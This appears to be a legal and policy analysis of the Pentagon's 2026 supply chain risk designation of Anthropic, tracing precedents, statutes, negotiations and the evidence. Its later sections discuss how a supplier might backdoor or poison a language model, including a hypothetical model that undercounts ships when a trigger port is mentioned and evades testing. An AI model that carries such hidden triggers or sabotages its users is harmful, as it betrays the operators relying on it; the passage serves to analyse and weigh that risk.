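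Some accounts describe earlier uses of Section 3252. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a law firm's advisory, states that the Pentagon had used it against Kaspersky and Huawei. This appears to be a mistake, because the known bans on both companies rest on other laws. Roll Call's *DOD workers bought thousands of Chinese electronics vulnerable to hacks, spying* (2019) reports that Pentagon auditors found the department kept buying from companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky until Congress outlawed the purchases. The department could still have secretly excluded a company from one sensitive system, but the purchases make a general exclusion unlikely.

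In a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic described the supply chain risk label as "never before publicly applied to an American company." In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the March order that temporarily blocked the designation, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made the broader claim, without the word "publicly." The available evidence supports only Anthropic's narrower version.

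### Kaspersky

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find Kaspersky's products on their systems and to begin removing them after 90 days. It acted under a general information security law that lets it respond to any "known or reasonably suspected" threat to federal systems, whether or not the threat is foreign.

Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, and it regularly downloads updates from its maker. The department feared that Russian intelligence could exploit this access, with or without Kaspersky's help. It cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that let the state compel companies to assist it. At a July 2018 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Access Denied* (2019), Representative Kathleen Rice said the FBI had reason to believe the programs contained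 back doors, though the department's public case did not include proof of one.

Kaspersky had a chance to reply in writing before the removals were due to begin, and did so, but the department confirmed its decision in December 2017. Days later, Congress banned the company's products across the government, including the Pentagon, in Section 1634 of that year's defense act. The ban took effect in October 2018.

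Kaspersky challenged both measures. It argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. In *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress had acted to prevent a future risk to federal systems rather than to punish the company. Congress therefore did not have to prove past wrongdoing or choose the narrowest remedy. The court did not decide whether the directive was lawful, because striking it down would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute remained in force.

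The decision gives the Pentagon only limited help in a case like Anthropic's, because the court was reviewing an act of Congress. Congress can ban a product without making findings, but a defense secretary acting under Section 3252 has only the authority Congress delegated and must first make the required findings.

### Huawei and ZTE

Congress also named Huawei and ZTE in Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act. It feared that the Chinese government could use their telecommunications equipment to spy on or disrupt American networks. The section also covers certain equipment from three other Chinese companies, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The defense secretary can add companies that the secretary reasonably believes are owned or controlled by the Chinese government, or otherwise connected to it.

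Part A of Section 889 stops agencies from buying the equipment. Part B stops them from contracting with any company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of a system, even if that system is unrelated to government work. A defense contractor with Huawei equipment in its commercial offices could therefore lose its federal business. Section 3252 has no similar provision. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite Part B as evidence that the government needed an act of Congress to restrict contractors' private business that extensively.

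Much of the public evidence against Huawei and ZTE came from a 2012 investigation by the House Intelligence Committee. Both companies testified, and the committee concluded that they had not fully answered questions about their ties to the Chinese state. It put further evidence in a classified annex. The public report gave reasons to distrust the companies but did not document a specific act of sabotage.

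Section 889 gave the companies no formal notice or hearing, and Congress generally does not have to give anyone a hearing before it passes a law. Huawei sued in Texas, arguing that Congress had punished it and denied it due process. A federal district court rejected the challenge in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* (2020), relying heavily on the Kaspersky decision.

### Acronis

Acronis sells backup and cybersecurity software. In September 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an order excluding the company from intelligence agencies' procurements. The order also requires those agencies to remove Acronis products from their systems and from systems that handle sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely restricted intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).

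Law firms give different dates for the order. It took effect on July 11, 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), but its entry in the government's contracting database is dated September 15. The General Services Administration announced on September 18 that it had removed Acronis products from its own listings. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) calls it the first "public" order, so there may have been earlier classified ones.

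The government did not publish a reason for the order, according to LexBlog. Endrias and Rozenshtein mention reported Russian ties. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* shows that the database entry refers readers to an announcement on JWICS, the intelligence agencies' top secret network, for more information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the evidence or be certain what the agencies feared.

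FASCSA entitled Acronis to notice of the council's recommendation and 30 days to respond. The exclusion has no end date, but it covers only the intelligence agencies and those compartmented systems. No court is known to have ruled on it.

### Xiaomi

The Pentagon also keeps a public list of companies it considers part of China's military-industrial system. This list is separate from supply chain designations. To list a company, the Pentagon has to show that it has the kind of connection to China's military or defense industry that the law describes, but not that it might tamper with its products.

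In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and other consumer electronics, under an earlier version of the program that Congress created in 1998. The main consequence was financial, because a presidential order barred Americans from investing in listed companies. Xiaomi received no notice beforehand.

The Pentagon based its listing of Xiaomi on the company's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award its founder had received from a Chinese government body. A federal judge in Washington blocked the listing in March 2021, finding that the Pentagon had probably misread the law and lacked substantial evidence. Two months later, the Pentagon agreed to remove the company. The same court also blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company.

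Xiaomi won under ordinary administrative law, so its case did not settle whether the Constitution entitles a listed company to notice. The D.C. Circuit answered that question five years later.

### Hesai and the right to reply

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act created the current list of "Chinese military companies." Listed companies cannot contract with the Pentagon and lose access to some contracts, grants and loans from the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy. The list grew in June 2026, when the Pentagon added dozens of entities, including some of China's largest publicly traded companies, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026).

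Hesai makes lidar, a laser-based sensor that helps vehicles measure distances and map their surroundings. The Pentagon first listed the company in January 2024. After Hesai sued, the Pentagon withdrew that listing in October and immediately issued a new one with additional grounds and evidence. The Pentagon did not show Hesai the new material or let the company respond first.

A district court upheld Hesai's second listing in July 2025. The evidence included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a military electronics supplier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The judge thought the evidence was enough to show that Hesai contributed to China's defense industry.

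The D.C. Circuit reversed on August 18, 2026. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to due process. The court did not decide whether the evidence was sufficient.

Under what courts call the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the Constitution guarantees a hearing to someone whose reputation the government damages only if the government also takes away a legal right, or if the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the person out of a trade. The rule about legal rights goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a particular woman. The notices disgraced her and took away a right that other residents had. The Supreme Court held that she should have had notice and a chance to be heard.

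Hesai was in a similar position, since the government had publicly labeled it a Chinese military company and federal law then made it ineligible for certain contracts. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted. The court replied that Hesai had lost the right to be considered, whether or not it would have won anything. The same principle prevents agencies from debarring a company without a fair procedure.

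To decide what the Pentagon should have done, the court turned to its earlier rulings on groups the State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations. Before a listing becomes final, the government must tell the company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence, and let it respond at least in writing. The government can keep classified evidence secret, and it can postpone these steps if it shows a specific need.

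The Pentagon argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties by moving assets or concealing ownership. The court accepted that this danger could justify acting before giving a warning, but saw no sign of it in Hesai's case. Hesai was publicly traded and the Pentagon had already listed it once, so it knew it was under scrutiny.

Finally, the Pentagon argued that the error made no difference because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the result. The court refused to assume this, because Hesai had been unable to answer the government's new evidence before the decision and nobody could know what effect its answer would have had.

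Even so, the court left Hesai on the list. It had done the same in two of the terrorism cases because of the security concerns the government raised, and it followed that approach here. The Pentagon had also listed Hesai again in June 2026, so canceling the 2024 decision would have achieved little. The court sent the case back to the Pentagon to give Hesai the process it was due, including a chance to argue its case, but Hesai remained ineligible for contracts in the meantime.

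A company that relies only on the second route can still lose. Four days earlier, in another opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), the court ruled on a challenge by DJI, a Chinese drone maker on the same list. DJI argued only that the stigma broadly prevented it from doing business, not that it had lost a legal right. The court rejected its due process claim but sent another part of the case back to the district court, according to *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026). DJI also stayed on the list.

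The Hesai ruling is relevant to Section 3252, which also does not require advance notice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the ruling in Anthropic's case nine days later. That court explained the lack of a notice requirement by saying that most targets would be foreigners without due process rights. The ruling complicates that explanation because Hesai, a Chinese company, won on due process, though a foreign company without an American subsidiary or other substantial ties to the United States might not.

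### Whether the law or only practice made the targets foreign

All of these companies were based abroad, but the laws behind the exclusions did not all require that.

| Company and measure | Does the law require a foreign tie? | Main concern | Chance to reply first | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky, 2017 directive | No | Russian access through antivirus software | Yes, before removals began | Court did not decide whether it was lawful |
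| Kaspersky, Section 1634 | Names the company | The same | No formal procedure | Upheld in 2018 |
| Huawei and ZTE, Section 889 | Names Chinese companies; additions need a tie to China's government | Chinese spying or disruption through network equipment | No formal procedure | Upheld in 2020 |
| Acronis, FASCSA order | No | Unpublished | Required by law | No known ruling |
| Xiaomi, 2021 listing | Yes | Support for China's military | No | Blocked; Pentagon removed it |
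| Hesai, Section 1260H | Yes | Support for China's military | No | Due process violation; still listed |

The fear of covert access clearly drove the measures against Kaspersky, Huawei and ZTE, and may have driven the Acronis order too. Xiaomi and Hesai are weaker comparisons, because their listings depended on their connections to China's military, not on what their products might do inside American systems. Their cases are useful mainly for showing what courts require of the Pentagon when it labels a company a security threat.

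The focus on foreign companies came from how the government applied the information security law, FASCSA, and Section 4713, rather than from their text. The same may be true of Section 3252, depending on what "adversary" means.

The government has also used its exclusion powers too rarely for the record to prove much about the law's limits. It has issued one public order under FASCSA, and the nuclear officials avoided their version of Section 3252 because it was slow and narrow, not because they thought it applied only to foreigners. The government has other ways to deal with an American company that plants malicious code, including search warrants, prosecution and debarment. It has fewer options against a company whose staff and servers are in Moscow or Shenzhen, so it would have more reason to use an exclusion power against that company even if the law treated both alike.

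Anthropic differs from the earlier companies more clearly in the reason for its exclusion than in its nationality. When the government explained the earlier exclusions, it was worried about a foreign state's influence over the supplier or the supplier's help to a foreign military. None of the known earlier cases began with a supplier openly refusing to let the government use its product in a particular way.

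## 2024 to March 2026: from a dispute over usage limits to two designations

### Claude enters defense work

American defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. Claude is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. It can write, analyze documents and produce computer code, and with the right tools it can carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the Pentagon came to use it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

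The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in its August 2026 ruling, and the two sides agreed on most of it. Anthropic controls the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave as intended, running safeguards that detect harmful requests and sometimes block them, and requiring customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has weaker safeguards. Its monitoring cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic wrote in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, that Claude Gov is also better at handling classified material, which the commercial version may refuse to handle.

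Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But every version banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting software select and attack targets without a human decision. These restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

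Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov, and the Pentagon's conduct fits that account. While the restrictions were in force, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets defense contractors, examined Anthropic for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to do classified work. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude for use with the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government data. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches of government.

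A facility clearance mainly concerns whether a company can keep secrets and whether foreign interests control it. Anthropic's clearance is good evidence that the Pentagon had found no hostile ties at the company, but weaker evidence about its software, because the agency that grants clearances does not certify every future version of a company's products.

### The demand for all lawful uses

The relationship changed in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

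From December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. They exchanged arguments and draft contract language. The district court found that the private talks stayed respectful.

Amodei objected to surveillance partly because Congress wrote the existing rules before AI could sift through huge quantities of information about Americans. In Anthropic's view, a program could comply with those rules and still be dangerous, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have answered this concern. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

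Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. Better models might eventually remove this objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

The Pentagon argued mainly that elected officials and military commanders, not suppliers, should decide how to use a weapon or tool within the law. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, not only Anthropic's. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases."

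The Pentagon also had a practical reason to oppose the limits. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who think the designation was unlawful, accept that a supplier that can restrict uses during a military operation creates a single point of failure. Michael later testified in writing that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted an approval role in military decisions and points out that it offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations.

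These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Offering exceptions makes a restriction more flexible, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether to grant one, possibly in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could have seen the offer as a concession while Michael thought it left the company with a veto.

The dispute does not seem to have been about anything the Pentagon was trying to do at the time. Amodei told officials he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, and Anthropic noted in its brief that Hegseth had never claimed to want Claude for either prohibited purpose. This supports Anthropic's argument that the restrictions did little to hinder the military, but it does not resolve the Pentagon's concern, since military planners must also consider future needs.

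Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

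### The ultimatum of February 24

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, in Washington. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had compromised it.

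Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, to give the president more control over industry. The act is best known for letting the government require a company to accept defense orders and fill them before its other customers' orders. The government can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Willfully refusing to comply is a crime. The Pentagon uses these priority orders routinely, mostly to get parts and materials on time.

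It is much less clear that the act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions, because giving a buyer priority is different from changing the seller's terms. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier can generally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, because it has never offered a model to any customer without one. The government could have replied that a usage policy is not a term of sale, or that its power to allocate services goes further. Speakers on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication, said only that the act would "potentially" have required Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court had to decide the question.

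The two threats rested on opposite assumptions about Claude. The government would compel supply only if it needed the product, whereas a designation meant that the product was too dangerous to buy. Some senators called the combination an "incoherent and extreme position," according to Venable. The Pentagon could answer that an unreliable supplier is more dangerous when its customer relies heavily on its product. That explains why the Pentagon might worry about Anthropic, but not why it would consider forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software to the military.

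The threats make more sense as bargaining. Government lawyers came close to confirming this in a March court filing, writing that if Anthropic had agreed to the government's term, "the challenged actions would not have occurred." This means that the dispute over contract terms was a necessary cause of the designation. It does not prove that the Pentagon's security concern was false, since a refusal could also have revealed something about the supplier.

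On February 26 Amodei published Anthropic's answer. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on Truth Social directing "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He declared that the government would not do business with the company again. But agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase out the technology, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during that period.

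The president cited no statute in his post. He supervises the executive agencies and can tell them what he wants them to buy, within the limits of procurement law and the Constitution. The post was an instruction to agencies, which then had to use whatever powers they had over their own contracts and computers. It was not a debarment or an exclusion under Section 3252 or Section 4713. A government-wide ban under FASCSA would have required orders from three officials after notice to Anthropic. As of early April the government had issued no such order, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

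That evening the General Services Administration took Anthropic off USAi.gov, a government AI site, and off its main list of suppliers approved to sell to agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP." By the following week the agency that maintains nuclear weapons had sent the company stop-work orders. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over military uses.

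### Hegseth's ban on contractors

A little over an hour after the president's post, Hegseth published his own order on X. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic," effective immediately. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement, and he called the decision "final."

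The contractor ban was by far the most extreme of the three. Taken literally, it applied to a company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to answer customers' emails, and also to companies that sold things to Anthropic. Amazon and Google both have large Pentagon contracts and provide the cloud computing that Anthropic needs to run its models. Anthropic's court disclosures list them as the only publicly held companies that own 10 percent or more of its stock. Under the ban's literal wording, they would have had to choose between doing business with Anthropic and doing business with the military.

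Hegseth's instruction to designate Anthropic was not itself a formal designation, and Just Security noted at the time that there was no information showing the Pentagon had carried it out. Four days later, the responsible officials signed the recommendation that Section 4713 requires.

The day after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide AI for classified work. It listed three limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If those limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI the kind of terms it had punished Anthropic for. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought OpenAI's limits might be less strict, because its published terms seemed to rely on existing law and Pentagon policy. The government can change its own policies, so it would have kept more control under OpenAI's contract.

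### The letters of March 3

Michael signed a risk memorandum on Monday, March 2. The next day, the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer recommended the designation, and Hegseth made written determinations under both statutes.

The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of Wednesday, March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here." He added that he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth, both dated March 3.

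In the letter under Section 3252, Hegseth stated the findings the statute requires, including that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The decision took effect immediately and had no end date. Anthropic could appeal to the Pentagon within 30 days, although the statute does not require that opportunity. Government lawyers said the legal effect was to exclude Anthropic, as a contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving national security systems.

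The letter under Section 4713 was broader and took effect immediately. Hegseth invoked all the procurement actions the section allows, for all covered procurements and all Anthropic products or services that met the statutory definitions. The letter could therefore exclude Claude from routine office systems as well as weapons and intelligence systems.

Section 4713 normally requires notice and 30 days to respond, but Anthropic had received neither. The letter did not explain the omission or give the facts behind the designation. On March 19, ten days after it sued, Anthropic learned that Hegseth had invoked the statute's exception for an "urgent national security interest." His explanation was a single sentence that repeated the words of the exception. Anthropic also received Michael's memorandum that day, in which he argued that the company might disable or secretly alter Claude.

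The exclusion under Section 4713 also seems to have gone further for contractors. In a March 19 filing, the government told the D.C. Circuit that contractors could not use Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts." In the California case over Section 3252, its lawyers took a less strict position and accepted the use of Claude under a general licence. The difference could reflect the two statutes, but Section 4713 also regulates whom a contractor hires as a subcontractor and does not mention every tool the contractor's employees use, so the government's broader statement is hard to derive from the text.

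Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, five days after receiving the letters, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

### The removal memorandum

On March 5 (March 6 according to Anthropic), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. The components also had to take the company off lists and online markets that help officials buy technology. Officials were to write the restriction into all current and future contracts with defense companies.

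Counting from March 5, the deadline was September 1, a few days after the end of the six-month period announced on February 27. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described that period as ending in August.

Neither statute covers the removal of installed software, so the Pentagon had to rely on its ordinary control over its own computers to remove it. To bind contractors, contracting officers had to add the restriction to each existing contract, by agreement or under a clause that allowed the change, because an internal memorandum does not by itself change a contract. They could include the restriction in new contracts from the start.

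Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in April that Hegseth had also canceled the $200 million agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* likewise reported that the contract had collapsed. The cancellation, too, would have needed a basis outside the two statutes, such as termination for convenience.

### The announcement compared with the statutes

The five measures of February 27 to March 5 differed in author, legal basis and effect, although news reports often treated them as one ban.

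| Measure | What it ordered | Legal basis | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | All agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | No statute cited | An instruction to agencies, which acted through their own contracts and systems |
| Hegseth's contractor ban, February 27 | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | No statute, as the government later conceded | No valid duty on contractors, but a threat to their Pentagon work |
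| Section 3252 letter, March 3 | Exclusion from national security systems | Section 3252 | Anthropic cannot be a contractor or subcontractor in those procurements |
| Section 4713 letter, March 3 | Every exclusion that Section 4713 allows | Section 4713 | Anthropic cannot be a contractor or subcontractor in the Pentagon's covered procurements |
| Removal memorandum, March 5 | Removal within 180 days and new contract terms | The Pentagon's control over its systems and contracts | Binds Pentagon components, and contractors once it is in their contracts |

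Suppose a company writes radar software for the Navy, runs a Navy payroll system under another contract, and uses Claude in a customer service business unrelated to the government. Both Navy contracts address supply chain risk. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon stop the company from hiring Anthropic as a subcontractor on the radar software, and Section 4713 also lets it do this for the payroll system. Neither statute lets the Pentagon interfere with the customer service business, but Hegseth told such companies in his post to stop using Claude there too.

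Anthropic made this point on the day of the announcement, arguing in a statement quoted by Venable that a designation under Section 3252 "cannot affect how contractors use Claude to serve other customers." The government's lawyers later conceded in the California case that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis. They asked the court to assume that he had not meant it literally, since he lacked the authority to impose it.

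A contractor could not safely have made the same assumption in March. Hegseth had called his decision final and never withdrew it. When a judge asked government lawyers that month to accept an order blocking the ban, they refused and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed." The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its suppliers, so even if the ban had no legal authority, it could have enforced it by quietly giving future contracts to companies that obeyed. Several law firms advised clients that they might do best to reconsider their ties to Anthropic.

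### The six-month phase-out

The phase-out drew immediate criticism. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued on March 2 that the government could not call Anthropic an acute threat and also leave its technology in military networks for six months. They cited a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes on Iran had used Anthropic's technology hours after the president announced his ban. Anthropic later argued that if the Pentagon could tolerate the risk for that long, it could have given the company 30 days to respond.

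The Pentagon could distrust Anthropic and still need time to replace Claude. People have built their work around it, a new model has to pass security tests, and removing a tool in the middle of a war could get someone killed. Hegseth alluded to this when he wrote that the six months would allow "a seamless transition." The Pentagon could also limit the danger in the meantime by keeping the version of Claude it had already tested and refusing new ones.

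This reply seems correct but limited. The phase-out shows that the Pentagon thought immediate removal would be worse than keeping Claude for a few more months, not that officials thought there was no risk. Section 3252 does not require an emergency, so a slow removal does not by itself violate it.

The reply does not explain why Anthropic could not have 30 days' notice under Section 4713. Notice would have delayed Anthropic's exclusion from procurements, but Claude would have stayed in the same systems either way. To justify skipping notice, the Pentagon needed to identify a harm that the month's delay could cause. Secrecy cannot have been the reason, since Hegseth had threatened Amodei with the designation in person and then announced it publicly. A better reason would be that contractors might have signed new deals with Anthropic during the month, making the eventual removal harder. But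 Hegseth did not give that reason in his determination, and it is hard to imagine many contractors signing such deals after his February 27 post.

The continuing negotiations are also harder to explain than the phase-out. A buyer may need to keep using a dangerous product while it finds a replacement, but that does not give it a reason to negotiate a new contract for the product. The Pentagon might say that Anthropic would have shown it could be trusted by accepting the terms. Accepting them would be a reasonable test of whether a supplier is cooperative, but a poor test for a saboteur, because a saboteur could also sign.

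## March to July 2026: the risk the Pentagon described and the evidence for it

Almost all of the Pentagon's reasoning for the designations is in the four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, its negotiator with Anthropic, signed on March 2, 2026. The DFARS calls for an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael later said in a sworn declaration that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganizations in 2025.

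The Pentagon had little else in its file. A vendor had completed a background report on Anthropic on February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but the report did not corroborate the risks Michael described, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). In August and September, courts in California and Washington reached opposite results in the two cases.

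### Michael's memorandum

Michael objected first to the usage restrictions. He wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He concluded that this met Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk.

He also described what Anthropic might do if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. It could "disable its technology," alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," or secretly alter it in advance. Someone with privileged access could "subtly poison the training data," the material a model learns from, to give the model a harmful function. Claude might also "drift," by which Michael meant get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party," perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

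Of these dangers, a usage restriction has an effect only if the customer obeys it, and shutting a model off requires access to the computers that run it. Poisoned training data could do harm without the customer's obedience or that access, because the fault would already be inside the model when it arrived.

To explain why Anthropic might do such things, Michael described a deteriorating relationship. He wrote that the risk was "potentially manageable" at first but rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it sought what he called an approval role in operational decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic then used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations, even though the existing terms clearly allowed it.

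Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to interfere with a military system. His evidence of hostility was mostly open disagreement. A supplier that criticizes its customer in the press may be unpleasant to work with, but the customer knows exactly what the supplier objects to.

### How Claude gets onto a classified network

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. During training, Anthropic adjusts the weights until the model responds the way the company wants. People can then use the model for a year without changing them.

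To put a version of Claude on a classified network, Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or one of its prime contractors. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test its security and behavior, according to sworn statements by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. The testers give the model prompts that resemble the real work and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not conduct or supervise the tests. After approval, a contractor runs the model on a classified system, which may be "air-gapped," meaning it has no connection to outside networks.

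From then on, Ramasamy said, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, change the model or turn it off. He wrote that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch,'" according to the March 20 news report *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026).

Anthropic also cannot make small updates to the Pentagon's copy of Claude, as a phone maker does with its software. It has to train and deliver a whole new model, which the Pentagon tests before replacing the old one. The Pentagon did this in June and November 2025. If it distrusts a new model, it can keep running the old one.

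These facts refute several of Michael's claims. Anthropic could not have shut Claude off during an operation. A deployed model does not drift, but it does go out of date and may handle new weapons or new slang badly because it never learned about them. The "operational veto" depended entirely on the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic and so has an interest in the case. But the Pentagon and its contractors run these networks, so they could easily have contradicted him if he was wrong. Michael's reply, filed on March 24, did not dispute Ramasamy's account. At a hearing that day, a government lawyer told the judge he was not aware of anyone at the Pentagon knowing that Anthropic could change its products without the department's consent. He added that the Pentagon was conducting an audit to find out. The U.S. District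 Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's later briefs in California did not claim the audit had found anything malicious.

Anthropic's staff can reach a deployed model only if the Pentagon lets them in. In another declaration, filed in the Washington case in April, Michael listed ways Anthropic could still affect Claude after delivery and mentioned the company's security-cleared engineers. Anthropic answered in its brief that these engineers get access only from the Pentagon and work under its supervision. An insider with access to a sensitive system is a real risk, but the Pentagon can deal with it by withdrawing the access.

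### What Anthropic could build into a new version

Anthropic says it can influence how its models operate for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment." A supplier that wanted to do harm could therefore try to plant something in the next version.

Suppose a supplier trains a model to analyze satellite images accurately, except that it undercounts the ships when a request mentions a particular port. Testers who never ask about that port would see nothing wrong. An expert could search ordinary software's code for such an instruction, but a model's behavior is spread across billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

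Testing still helps a great deal. Anthropic pointed out that the government can test any aspect of a model's behavior, and the Pentagon tests the kinds of tasks it plans to use the model for. But the government can't test every behavior, because users can phrase requests in endless ways.

The air gap also makes sabotage harder. A supplier with no connection to the network could not wait for a particular operation and then decide to ruin it. It would have to choose what would trigger the sabotage months earlier, without knowing what users would ask, and hope that no tester or ordinary user set it off by accident.

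### The government changes its emphasis

The government first described a risk that Anthropic would interfere with military operations. In a declaration on March 17, Michael wrote that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off "before or during a military operation." Government lawyers argued in a filing the same week that the Pentagon did not have to tolerate a risk to critical systems "at pivotal moments."

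Anthropic filed Ramasamy's technical answer on March 20. In his next declaration, four days later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates and no longer mentioned interference during an operation. In later California briefs, the government described the threat as "model poisoning" and wrote that whether Anthropic had real-time access to deployed models "is not DoW's true concern."

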